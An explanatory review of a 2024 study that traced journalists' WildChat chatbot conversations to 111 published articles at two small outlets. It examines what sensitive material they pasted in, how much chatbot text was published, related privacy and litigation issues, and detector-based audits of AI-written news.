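# Generative AI and privacy in journalism: the 2024 study by Brigham, Mireshghallah and colleagues

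## What did the researchers study, and how did they find journalists in chatbot logs?

In *Developing Story* (2024), Brigham, Gao and three colleagues at the University of Washington studied how journalists at two small news outlets used AI chatbots to write articles. The researchers searched a public collection of real chatbot conversations and matched 78 of them to 111 articles on the outlets' websites. The journalists had pasted in sensitive material, including confidential correspondence with sources and articles by other news organisations. They then published the chatbot's text with little change. In the median case, about 62% of the words in the chatbot's draft appeared in the same order in the published article.

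Brigham and colleagues keep both outlets anonymous. Agency A is a local outlet in southern California, and Agency B covers a small nation in the Mediterranean region.

The team includes researchers in computer security and language processing. Natalie Grace Brigham, the first author, was completing a master's degree in the university's Security Lab when the paper first appeared. Tadayoshi Kohno supervised her thesis on AI-generated non-consensual imagery, according to the lab's notice *Congratulations Grace!* (2024). Kohno co-directed the lab until 2025, and Franziska Roesner, another author, is on its faculty. Niloofar Mireshghallah, the last author, was then a postdoctoral researcher working on privacy and language models. One of her two advisers, Yejin Choi, had helped create the collection of conversations used in the study. The remaining author is Chongjiu Gao.

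### What surveys had left open

Earlier research on chatbots in newsrooms had relied mostly on journalists' own accounts of what they did. The main example is a survey for the Associated Press by Diakopoulos, Cools and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI in Journalism*. The AP shared the survey through its email lists, social media and Slack groups between 4 and 22 December 2023, and 292 people in the news industry answered. Of these, 73.8% said they or their organisation had used generative AI.

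That wording is so broad that an executive could truthfully answer yes without ever having opened a chatbot. Only 18.3% of the respondents were reporters, while 34.5% were editors and 20% were executives. Of the 181 people who answered a follow-up question about tasks, 126 mentioned producing text, such as headlines, social media posts and story drafts. Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, reported this as nearly 70% of the newsroom staff surveyed. But the question went only to people who had already reported some use, so the share of all 292 respondents is closer to 43%.

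The answers about ethics are harder to interpret. Only four of 174 respondents named privacy or data protection as a concern. Of the 34 who proposed banning some uses, 19 would ban generating entire pieces of content. A survey can't show whether people who hold that view act on it, and someone who hides chatbot use from an editor has little reason to report it to a researcher. Some respondents doubted that their own newsrooms could detect chatbot use. Twelve worried that colleagues would not disclose it, and one asked, "How do I know for sure whether specific paragraphs were AI generated?"

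The other earlier work that Brigham and colleagues list doesn't fill this gap, because none of it involved watching a working journalist produce a story. Gondwe studied how useful ChatGPT was to journalists in sub-Saharan Africa, where it was limited by how little African material its training data contained. Other researchers tried the software themselves. Pavlik wrote an essay with ChatGPT, and Bdoor and Habes had a GPT model generate news content.

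### WildChat

The conversations come from WildChat, a dataset that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built by offering free access to two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers host AI models and demonstrations. One ran on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, both models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Anyone could use the chatbots without an account.

In exchange, users agreed to release their chats. On an opening screen, the team told them it might collect whatever they typed, the chatbot's answers, and technical details of their device and connection. It might also publish the data, share it with third parties, and keep it for as long as necessary. To reach the chatbot, users had to accept these terms and then agree again, in a pop-up window, specifically to publication and sharing. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team gathered just over a million conversations from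 about 205,000 internet addresses.

Before release, Zhao and colleagues ran software over the text to remove personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. They published each user's location only as a country and state. They also hashed the IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, replacing each with a scrambled code that hides the address. The same address always gives the same code, so readers of the data can still group the conversations that came from it.

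The removal of PII was far from complete. In *Trust No Bot*, a related study of WildChat, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a different detector over samples of the released conversations and found some form of PII in more than 70% of queries, mostly names of people and organisations. Zhao and colleagues had considered it infeasible to trace a conversation back to an individual user. That may be right for the scrambled addresses and coarse locations, but these measures offer much less protection to a user whose chatbot text later appears on a news site.

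This kind of log is useful for studying journalism because it records journalists doing their jobs, rather than describing them to a researcher. Each conversation contains the journalist's instruction, the input material (the text the journalist pasted in for the chatbot to work from) and the resulting draft, all with a time stamp. No respondent could reconstruct all of this from memory. Once researchers find the published article, they can compare it with the draft and the input.

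The people in the log are an unusual group, though. Zhao and colleagues expect that many users work in computing, because of where the team hosted the chatbots, and that others came from the Reddit forums where people shared the link. They also suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a service that required registration. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that some people may have chosen WildChat to hide their activity. They also found that a few heavy users account for much of the material. Story writing is the most common task across all conversations, but several other tasks are more common in a sample with one conversation per IP address.

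The missing journalists probably include those whose employers pay for a chatbot or run one in-house, and those who read the consent screen and left. Both groups may well be more careful about privacy than the journalists who stayed. A newsroom that runs its own system, for example, has at least considered privacy.

### From 650,000 conversations to 111 articles

Brigham and colleagues worked with a version of WildChat containing 650,000 conversations, too many to read. Each conversation has one or more turns, and a turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply. The researchers first kept only the turns containing four or more types of personally identifiable information (PII), then read the remaining turns, about 5,000, by hand.

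The filter is a reasonable way to find journalism, because local news stories contain many names, organisations and contact details. But so do job and visa applications, which also appear in WildChat, so the filter could not replace reading the conversations.

The researchers identified two news outlets through this reading. They then searched all 650,000 conversations using location keywords, which could find conversations from the same outlets that contained too little PII to pass the original filter.

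Anyone can ask a chatbot for a news story, so the researchers checked whether the candidate conversations had led to published articles by comparing the chatbot's output with articles on the two outlets' websites. Finding the same text in both places is much stronger evidence of a link to a newsroom than the conversation's subject or the user's location.

One researcher then sorted the input material into types, such as press releases, interviews and emails. A single turn could contain several types. A second researcher checked the sorting, which catches slips but is a weaker safeguard than having two people label everything separately, because the checker has already seen the first person's answer.

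The team ended up with 78 conversations, 62 from Agency A and 16 from Agency B, and matched them to 111 published articles. There are more articles than conversations because a journalist could work on several stories in one conversation. The conversations contained 148 turns in total, 107 from Agency A and 41 from Agency B, based on the percentages that Brigham and colleagues give for each task. Agency B's conversations were therefore longer on average.

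On their conference poster, Brigham and colleagues reported that 83.1% of the prompts (123 turns) were for generating articles, 12.8% (19) were for headline work and 4.1% (6) were for editing existing articles. The median time from the chatbot's draft to publication was one day.

### How far the sample reaches

Two outlets can show that a practice exists but not how common it is, and nobody knows how many other journalists used WildChat without the filter catching them. The study's percentages therefore shouldn't be read as figures for journalism at large.

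The filter also makes the study's best-known finding, that journalists in the sample had pasted in personal details, less surprising, because the researchers found these outlets by looking for text full of such details. The keyword search reduces this bias, since it brought in conversations regardless of how much PII they held, but it covered only outlets that the filter had already picked out. An outlet whose reporters removed names before using the chatbot would probably not have been included in the study.

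Matching chatbot drafts to published articles biases the sample in another way. It would tend to miss drafts that journalists threw away, which have no published counterpart, and drafts they completely rewrote, which would be hard to recognise. Brigham and colleagues could hardly have avoided this, because without a match they had no proof that a journalist was involved. The median of 62% therefore describes drafts that were published in recognisable form, and may overstate how much of the chatbot's writing these journalists usually kept.

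The conversations may come from very few people. In *WildVis*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) present a search tool for chatbot logs, which they tested by looking for a case from the journalism study. They used a single hashed IP address to trace 15 conversations to what they describe as one user. Brigham and colleagues count 16 conversations for Agency B, so most of the evidence on Agency B probably comes from one person.

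This is still an inference, because colleagues who share an office connection can share an address, and the one user could be several people. Zhao and colleagues also noticed that some users' addresses changed even during a conversation, so the sixteenth could easily belong to the same person. If the inference is right, differences between the two agencies may partly be differences between individuals, and Agency B's figures are weak evidence about its newsroom as a whole.

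The conversations also involve older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which much stronger ones have since replaced. A journalist today might give a chatbot different work or have less reason to edit the result. A repeat of the study would have far more conversations to search, because WildChat has grown to about 4.7 million, some of them with later reasoning models, according to the description of *WildChat-4.8M-Full*.

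### The June and December versions

Brigham and colleagues first posted the paper on 19 June 2024 as *Breaking News: Case Studies of Generative AI's Use in Journalism*. They revised it on 3 December 2024 and changed the main title to *Developing Story*. Brigham presented it that month at a workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

The December revision is milder in tone. The authors dropped the word "Alarmingly" and softened a sentence about journalistic integrity, and the new title better suits a small set of cases. But the revision is more specific about privacy, adding detail about a source's private WhatsApp chat that had ended up in a chatbot conversation.

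The change of tone matters for readers who know the study only through other people's accounts. Deng and colleagues cite the June version and describe the journalists as "misusing" a chatbot. In the December abstract, Brigham and colleagues describe what the journalists did and call for research into what counts as responsible use.

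## What did the journalists paste in, and who could have seen it?

More than half of what the journalists gave the chatbot came from outside their newsrooms, such as press releases and other outlets' articles. Some of the rest was more private, and in the most serious case a journalist pasted in a whole WhatsApp conversation that included details about the health of a source's children. That text went to OpenAI and the WildChat team, and then into a dataset that anyone could download.

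### The input material

Brigham and colleagues counted 182 pieces of input material and sorted them into ten types.

| Type of input material | Agency A | Agency B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft or other (drafts and unidentified text) | 39 | 9 | 48 |
| Press release | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Another outlet's news article | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| Interview | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Report by a government or organisation | 12 | 2 | 14 |
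| Event posting | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Organisation's website | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| The agency's own article | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Email from a source or editor | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Social media post | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **137** | **45** | **182** |

The paper's summary figure for Agency A doesn't match these counts. Brigham and colleagues write that external sources supplied over two-thirds of the material at Agency A and about half at Agency B. They count press releases, other outlets' articles, reports, event postings, organisations' websites and social media posts as external. These make up 83 of 137 pieces at Agency A, or 61%, and 21 of 45 at Agency B, or 47%.

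The true shares could be higher, because the researchers labelled a piece as external only when they found the same wording online. A press release that had disappeared from the web would probably have ended up under "draft or other".

That category is the largest, with 48 pieces, and it mixes unpublished drafts with text that the researchers couldn't identify, so the number of drafts is unknown. That number matters for privacy because a draft can contain names and allegations that an editor later cuts.

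Brigham and colleagues also describe 9% of the material as potentially private conversations, which matches the 16 interviews. Adding the five emails, all from Agency B, gives 21 pieces, or 11.5%. But neither percentage measures how much confidential material the journalists shared. People usually give interviews expecting a reporter to quote them, and the researchers say most of the interviews contained nothing sensitive, though they don't say how many did.

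Press releases were the most common identified type of material pasted in at Agency A, while other outlets' articles made up a third of everything pasted in at Agency B. In 13 of Agency B's 34 requests for an article, journalists gave the chatbot only other outlets' reporting. That raises questions about copying and credit more than about privacy.

### The WhatsApp conversation

Some of the interviews were email or chat logs, and others were transcripts of recorded conversations. One was a complete WhatsApp conversation that included the source's phone number and sensitive details about their children, including health conditions. Brigham and colleagues object that the source did not know about this exposure or agree to it.

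The journalist had accepted WildChat's terms, but could not accept them on behalf of the source. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why. Under this theory, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and what terms the sender and recipient understand to apply.

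A parent who tells a reporter about a child's illness expects the reporter, and perhaps an editor, to read the message. The parent may also expect some of it to appear in print, after the reporter has decided what the story needs. Pasting the whole conversation into WildChat sent it to new recipients on very different terms. The children are in a worse position than the parents, because the details were about them and they may have had no say even in the original conversation.

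Reporters already pass their sources' words through outside companies, such as email and transcription services. That is a fair defence of the journalist for sending text to a chatbot provider, though its strength depends on what the provider does with the text. It does not justify putting the conversation in a public dataset, which no source would expect.

The objection in *Developing Story* about the source's consent fits the theory of contextual integrity well, although the paper never uses the term. The theory is central to Mireshghallah's other work, including a 2023 benchmark that tests whether language models can identify what information they should disclose.

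### How a quotation led back to a conversation

The study itself gave readers another way to find the conversations. The June version quoted one journalist's instruction to the chatbot word for word. In September 2024, Deng and colleagues reported that when they typed a phrase from that quotation into WildVis, their search tool, the only result was the original conversation. Selecting the scrambled IP address then brought up the same user's other chats. This took no special skill, and keyword searches in the tool took about half a second on average.

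They did the same with a phrase from *Trust No Bot*, the related study of WildChat by Mireshghallah and colleagues, and again found the conversation. *Trust No Bot* had changed names and other personal details in the examples it printed, but this gives little protection when the rest of the wording is real and the full dataset is searchable.

Deng and colleagues also found that a user who appeared to work for an immigration services firm had exposed clients in the same way, by pasting in sensitive information about them.

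By December, Brigham and colleagues reported that WildChat's makers had removed the journalists' conversations from the public dataset after the researchers alerted them. The removal makes the conversations harder to find, but it doesn't delete copies that people had already downloaded. The search by Deng and colleagues also worked after the June version appeared, so for a time any reader could have used the quotation to find the conversation.

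Brigham and colleagues acknowledge that the metadata and verbatim text they provide could identify the two outlets. They defend including this material on grounds of scientific rigour, and exact quotations do let other researchers check whether a paper describes its evidence fairly. But researchers who want to quote a public log can first ask its makers to remove the conversation, and paraphrase it until they do. A paraphrase is harder to check, but that seems a small drawback when the conversation contains other people's private details.

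### What automatic filters miss

Mireshghallah and colleagues found that the rule-based software WildChat's makers used to remove PII often missed details that were not neatly formatted.

*Trust No Bot* used a sample of 5,000 English-language conversations, with no more than one from each scrambled IP address. GPT-4 labelled each conversation by task and sensitive topic. The researchers checked 20 conversations for each label by hand and dropped any label that was right less than 70% of the time. The figure of more than 70% of queries containing PII came from a separate step, in which they ran a commercial detector from Microsoft over their samples.

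That figure overstates how often users exposed a real person. The detector also counts organisation names, and many of the personal names come from stories that users asked the chatbot to write, about people who may be fictional. The 48% rate for translation requests may be more relevant to newsrooms, since people often translate text that someone else wrote.

The detector also misses a lot of sensitive information. Almost 15% of the queries mentioned a sensitive topic that isn't PII, such as sexual preferences or drug use. Users also pasted in private text messages and work emails, which can be revealing even without a name. In the WhatsApp case, a filter might have caught the phone number but let through the children's health conditions. Someone who knew the family could easily recognise them from what remained.

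*Trust No Bot* is the most detailed study of WildChat's privacy problems, but it doesn't measure how often people paste in other people's correspondence, which is the behaviour that matters most for journalists' sources. The researchers had a label for quoted emails and messages, but they dropped it, along with some others, because GPT-4 applied it too inaccurately.

### Ordinary chatbot accounts

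Unlike commercial chatbots, WildChat existed to publish conversations. But a journalist with an ordinary chatbot account still gives the provider a copy of everything they paste in, and the provider's policies largely determine what happens to that copy.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), is the most thorough comparison of those policies. The Stanford team read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six companies appear to train their models on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, because its privacy policy did not mention AI training and the researchers had to rely on a notice inside its chatbot. Anthropic had asked users to opt in until it announced a change in August 2025.

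Companies generally excluded business customers' chats from training, while consumers had to opt out. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic let them do so, but King and colleagues found no clear way to opt out at Meta. Only Microsoft said it removed details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training on them.

According to Bradshaw's (2026) guide for journalists, *How to judge (and minimise) the risk of using sensitive information*, these defaults were still in place for the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude in August 2026. He adds that opting out has limits. For example, Anthropic's updated policy still lets it train on conversations that its systems flag for safety review.

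Training a model on a document is very different from showing that document to another user, though, and Bradshaw says there are no publicly documented cases of a chatbot doing the latter. A language model learns statistical relationships between pieces of words and does not normally look up the documents it was trained on. One sensitive memo about Microsoft's hiring policies would have little effect on a model already trained on a huge amount of text about Microsoft.

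Bradshaw's reasoning is less comforting for local reporters. He contrasts the Microsoft memo with a list of a predator's victims, whose names hardly appear anywhere else. If a company trained a model on that list, it would be much of the model's training data about those people, so the model would be more likely to reproduce it. Many of a small outlet's sources are in a similar position because little about them is online.

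A leak of this kind would also be hard to recognise. Chatbots often invent facts about obscure people, so someone who received a true private detail could not easily confirm it. The absence of documented cases is therefore reassuring about large, obvious leaks, but it is much weaker evidence against small ones. Bradshaw also points to research on extraction attacks, in which people try to recover training data from a model.

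Other kinds of exposure are better documented:

- **Retention.** King and colleagues found that Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and kept those that human reviewers had read for three years. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training, and for five years otherwise. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon kept at least some chats indefinitely.
- **Staff access.** Google and OpenAI said that people may review chats to improve the models, and Google warned users not to enter confidential information. Contract workers reviewing chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying details. From chats the workers shared, the reporters were able to identify at least one person.
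- **Shared links.** Some users have made their own chats public by creating a link to share. In 2025, the investigator Henk van Ess found more than 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that anyone could locate with advanced search techniques. OpenAI then removed the option that let search engines find shared chats. Bradshaw reports that van Ess found another 90,000, from several chatbots, in July 2026.

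Exposure through a shared chat is the easiest to avoid, since it requires the user to share the chat. A journalist has much less control over whether the provider keeps a conversation or lets its staff read it, and a provider that keeps a conversation may later have to hand it to a court.

### The order for 20 million chats

The largest known demand for chatbot conversations came from news organisations. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other outlets brought similar cases. They asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations to measure how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, and the outlets accepted while reserving the right to ask for more. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample for relevant chats rather than hand over all of it.

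Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs, and District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein held Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy against the logs' relevance. He pointed to the sample's limited size, OpenAI's removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting use of the data.

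The sample consists of randomly chosen consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). It excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Business accounts, and customers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API). WildChat's chatbots ran on the API, so the conversations Brigham and colleagues studied should not be in the sample. OpenAI said only the Times's outside lawyers and their technical consultants would be able to read the chats.

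In May 2025, Wang issued a separate order that affected more accounts, telling OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team subscribers and many API customers, but not Enterprise or Edu. For a time, a reporter on an affected plan could delete a chat without OpenAI erasing it. OpenAI later restored users' control over deletion, according to its running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*.

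Removing identifying details doesn't necessarily protect a reporter's work, because a source's story could still be readable even with every name removed. A November 2025 news report, *OpenAI slams court order*, quotes a filing in which OpenAI said its process for removing such details was not meant to remove private information that doesn't identify anyone. OpenAI gave the example of a hypothetical Washington Post reporter using ChatGPT to help prepare an article.

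OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, according to a motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), the outlets suing the company. Wang estimated this at over a thousand redactions per conversation and called the data "unusable". Redaction this heavy defeats the purpose of handing over the logs, though light redaction can leave an unpublished story exposed.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before the company added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

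In July the outlets asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted billions of conversations and concealed its ability to search the rest. OpenAI replied in August that the outlets were mischaracterising events and objecting to routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). In early November the court had still not ruled on the main copyright question, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

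OpenAI presents the case as an invasion of privacy by the Times. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, puts more of the responsibility on OpenAI, arguing in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cared about privacy would not collect so much data or keep it longer than necessary. His argument matters for newsrooms because a court can't order a provider to hand over a conversation that no longer exists.

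### Subpoenas for a reporter's prompts

A random sample of 20 million chats is unlikely to expose any particular reporter, but a subpoena aimed at that reporter is a more direct threat. The media lawyer David Bodney discusses this risk in *Could journalists’ AI prompts be subpoenaed?*, an interview published by the Howard Center, Arizona State University's investigative journalism centre.

Bodney thinks that the First Amendment's protection of the press should cover a reporter's prompts in some circumstances. The protection is likely to be stronger when the reporter is not a party to the lawsuit, and weaker when someone is suing the reporter for defamation, because the reporter's state of mind then becomes part of the case. A prompt written while preparing the story could be better evidence of bias or malice than anything the reporter later says in court.

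In one WildChat conversation, a user at Agency B wrote the kind of prompt he has in mind, telling the chatbot to disguise its reliance on another outlet's article. In a dispute over copying, that instruction would be strong evidence that the user meant to hide the source.

Bodney compares prompts to emails and reporters' notes, which lawyers already demand in such cases. He advises newsrooms to set a consistent rule for how long they keep prompts, and warns that deleting them after a threat from the subject of a story would be very risky. Keeping them can also help the reporter, since a record of careful questions may show that the reporting was fair.

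## How much of the chatbot's writing was published?

The journalists mostly asked the chatbot for whole articles, and they usually published the result by the next day. The drafts clearly became the articles, but the median overlap of 62% between the two is weaker evidence of how carefully anyone edited or checked the text. Later research suggests that many other newspapers publish AI-generated text, mostly without telling readers.

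### What the journalists asked for

Requests for whole articles made up 123 of the 148 turns. Agency A made 18 of the 19 headline requests, and Agency B made all six requests to edit an existing article. The text of *Developing Story* puts headline requests at 14.5% of turns, but the paper's table and the authors' poster put them at 12.8%, which matches the count of 19.

In 21 requests for an article, the only input was material from the "draft or other" category, so the journalist may already have written a version.

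In at least 51 of the 123 article requests, though, the journalist pasted in only one kind of outside document: press releases in 19 requests, other outlets' articles in 19, and reports by governments or organisations in 13. These journalists had to add any reporting of their own after the chatbot wrote its draft, unless they had typed it into the instruction.

### Measuring how much of a draft survived

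Brigham and colleagues compared each draft with the published article using a score called ROUGE-L recall. Chin-Yew Lin introduced the ROUGE measures in *ROUGE* (2004) to grade computer-written summaries against human ones.

ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come in between. To get the recall score, the researchers divided the length of that series by the number of words in the draft.

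Suppose a chatbot drafts the sentence "The council approved the new park budget on Tuesday", and the newspaper prints "The city council approved the park budget late on Tuesday". Eight of the draft's nine words, all except "new", appear in the printed sentence in the same order, so the score is 8/9, or 0.89. The added words "city" and "late" do not affect the score.

The median score was 0.62, which Brigham and colleagues interpret as limited human editing. They point out that privacy and policy researchers treat a score of 0.5 as high. But that benchmark comes from different problems, such as tracing health news to press releases, where a high score suggests that one text derives from another. It provides little evidence of how much editing is normal. A better comparison would be the share of a human reporter's draft that remains after editing at the same outlets, which could easily be more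 than 62%.

The journalists also published quickly. At Agency A, 48 of the 79 matched articles appeared the day after the conversation, and at Agency B, 19 of 32 appeared the same day. The longest delay was 38 days. These dates limit how long most journalists could have spent on a draft, but local news is often published this quickly without a chatbot, and an hour is enough to check a short article.

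### Two articles from prompt to publication

Brigham and colleagues describe one article from each agency in detail. At Agency B, a user pasted in another outlet's article and asked GPT-4 to turn it into a story for immediate release. The score was 0.45 between the input and the draft, and 0.71 between the draft and the published article. This suggests that the chatbot changed the other outlet's wording more than the journalist changed the chatbot's, though part of the difference may come from the chatbot shortening the text.

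The agency published the article the same day. In one visible edit, the journalist replaced a percentage with a rough fraction. That kind of change lowers the score without adding any reporting.

The article from Agency A took more work. The user supplied an interview transcript, a draft, an earlier story from the agency and text from an organisation's website, and asked for an objective news story with direct quotations. In another turn, the user supplied only the interview and asked for part of a larger story. The article published the next day drew on the chatbot's two drafts, which scored 0.62 and 0.40.

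Scoring the two drafts separately can make an article like this look more heavily edited than it was. When a journalist takes passages from two drafts, the unused parts of each lower that draft's score, even if every sentence in the article came from the chatbot.

The same user later pasted in the finished article and asked for a headline. The agency published the chatbot's headline word for word that day, for a score of 1.00. A perfect score is less surprising for a headline than for an article because headlines are so short.

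### Rewriting other outlets' stories

Both agencies fairly often gave the chatbot other outlets' articles to rewrite. One user at Agency B told the chatbot to disguise its reliance on another outlet's article, but to credit that outlet for very sensitive information. This suggests that the user understood attribution and wanted it mainly where a claim might cause trouble.

Brigham and colleagues found both the rewriting and the concealment concerning. They note that the original articles may be under copyright and that attribution is central to their own work as academics.

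The concealment seems harder to defend than the rewriting. Copyright generally protects a news story's wording rather than its facts, so a thorough rewrite may be lawful, and newsrooms have long followed up one another's stories. But hiding the source deprives the original reporters of credit and misleads readers. If the first article contains an error, the second will probably repeat it, and readers may take the two articles as independent confirmation. Brigham and colleagues don't report how often the published articles credited the outlets they drew on, so the instruction is evidence of one user's intent, not of what readers saw.

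### Does a score of 0.62 mean limited editing?

Brigham and colleagues call the score a proxy for how much the journalists changed the chatbot's text, and acknowledge that they may have missed some conversations. Several problems they don't discuss make it less certain that the journalists edited little.

One is the matching method, which tends to miss heavily rewritten drafts, so high scores were likely from the start.

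Common words also raise the score. The unrelated sentence "The mayor said the school on Main Street opened Tuesday" shares four words, in the same order, with the draft about the park budget ("the", "the", "on" and "Tuesday"), which gives it a score of 0.44. ROUGE-L counts matching words scattered across a text the same as an unbroken run of them (*A comprehensive review of automatic text summarization techniques*, 2023). Scoring each draft against an unrelated article from the same outlet would show how much of the 0.62 is due to ordinary English.

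Some of the shared words did not come from the chatbot originally. If a draft includes an interview quotation and the journalist rightly keeps it, the score counts those words as surviving chatbot text. The same is true of names, titles and phrases that the chatbot copied from a press release.

Adding new reporting does not lower the score. If a chatbot writes a 300-word draft and a reporter keeps 186 of those words and adds 714 more, the draft still scores 0.62, although it supplied only about a fifth of the 900-word article. A companion measure called precision would be lower in this case. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) explains that precision divides the length of the same common subsequence by the length of the other text, which here would be the article. Brigham and colleagues report only recall.

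The score also cannot show whether anyone checked the facts. A reporter may phone every source, find no mistakes and leave the draft unchanged, or may polish every sentence without noticing that a date is wrong.

The journalists are unlikely to have used the drafts only for ideas, because the matched passages are too similar. But the evidence supports claims about oversight less well than it supports the claim that much of the chatbot's text reached readers.

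### Searching the two outlets with GPTZero

WildChat would have captured only some of the two outlets' chatbot use, so Brigham and colleagues also looked for AI-generated text on the outlets' websites. They collected articles published between January 2020 and 15 April 2024, randomly chose 585 from each outlet, and ran them through GPTZero, a detector that estimates the probability that a language model wrote a text.

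High probabilities became noticeably more common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Brigham and colleagues matched 111 chatbot-written articles and conclude that the agencies probably published many more, but they don't estimate how many.

The researchers caution that GPTZero's results cannot establish for certain who wrote each article. The change over time is more convincing than the result for any single article because the older articles act as a rough control. If GPTZero were mistaking an outlet's house style for a chatbot's, it should have done so before 2022 as well.

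The researchers knew that a chatbot had drafted the matched articles, so they could use them to test the detector, GPTZero. They plotted its scores for these articles but did not report what share it recognised as chatbot-written. That figure would have helped readers judge how many other chatbot-drafted articles it missed.

### The 2025 audit of American newspapers

A much larger study by Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, gives a better idea of how far the practice has spread. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, another detector, flagged 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated.

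The rate was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. This is consistent with Agency A being a local outlet that relied on a chatbot, but it doesn't mean that most small papers do. Half of the smaller papers had rates below about 3%, and a minority of heavy users raised the average. Russell and colleagues also had circulation figures for only about half of the newspapers.

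Pangram flagged 27.7% of weather stories but only 5.2% of stories on crime, law and justice, where a careless disclosure to a chatbot could do more harm.

Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI, so few readers would have known about it. The abstract of the version they published at a conference in July 2026 still gives an earlier count, five out of 100.

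Tobitt (2025), in *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated*, cites a short disclosure on a PennLive weather story, which explained that generative AI had produced the first draft and that staff had reviewed and edited it. A similar note would fit many of the articles from Agencies A and B, if their staff did review the drafts. Brigham and colleagues don't report whether any of those articles carried one.

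#### Errors in the flagged articles

Russell and colleagues also checked whether the published text was accurate, which ROUGE-L cannot measure. They manually reviewed 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, meaning a fluent statement that is false or unfaithful to its source, in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. In one article labelled AI-generated, most of the quotations from a Board of Commissioners meeting did not match the transcript. In another, a newspaper got its own printing schedule wrong.

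This is the best evidence here that newspapers publish chatbot text without adequate checking. But AI may not have caused the whole difference, because the two groups may have come from different kinds of newspapers, and an understaffed newsroom may make more mistakes with or without a chatbot. The 5% figure presumably includes ordinary human errors. The 41% figure doesn't apply to all the flagged articles, because the comparison excluded those that Pangram had labelled as a mix of human and AI writing.

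#### How far to trust the detector

Four of the eight authors work for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, according to FE News. The company benefits if people believe that undisclosed AI writing is common and that its product can find it.

The audit includes some checks that don't depend on trusting the company. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when almost nobody was using ChatGPT. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 190 of the audit's 186,507 news articles, but it flagged roughly 17,000. Opinion pieces in national newspapers are not much like local weather reports, though, so the error rate for local news could be higher.

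The researchers also ran GPTZero on 1,000 of the articles. It agreed with Pangram on 490 of the 500 that Pangram had labelled human-written, but on only 392 of the 500 that Pangram had labelled AI-generated. Russell and colleagues think much of the disagreement probably arises because the detectors treat mixed text differently. The 9.1% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate rather than an exact count.

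Even a perfect detector could not show who had used the chatbot. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports Pangram's finding that 48% of releases on PR Newswire, a large American distributor, contained AI-generated text in June 2026, about double the rate a year earlier. A local reporter who copies from one of these releases could publish AI-generated text without using a chatbot. The WildChat study avoids this problem because its conversations show the journalists making the requests.

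The conversations also show what the journalists pasted into the chatbot, which no detector can recover from a published article. If a reporter gives a chatbot a source's medical history and leaves it out of the story, the article will contain no trace of the disclosure.

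## What should newsrooms do, and does the advice fit what was found?

*Developing Story* calls for more research into responsible use, clear guidelines that journalists and computer scientists refine together, better AI literacy, and "nudges", design features that steer users towards a safer choice without forbidding the riskier one. It gives no detailed rules and does not test any remedy. News organisations have published more specific rules, and the clearest would have covered the WhatsApp conversation. But privacy rules do not address uncredited rewriting, and in one sample, most newspapers that appeared to use AI had no public policy on it.

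### Warnings before sending

A nudge could be a warning shown before a message leaves the journalist's computer. Software would check the message for patterns such as phone numbers and email addresses, highlight any it finds, and offer to remove them, while still letting the journalist send the message unchanged. The check has to run on the journalist's own device, because a provider that scans messages on its servers has already received them.

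In the WhatsApp case, a warning about the source's phone number might have made the journalist reconsider the whole conversation. It might also have backfired, because a journalist who deletes the number when asked may feel that the problem is solved and send the children's health details anyway. Software also can't determine what a reporter has promised a source.

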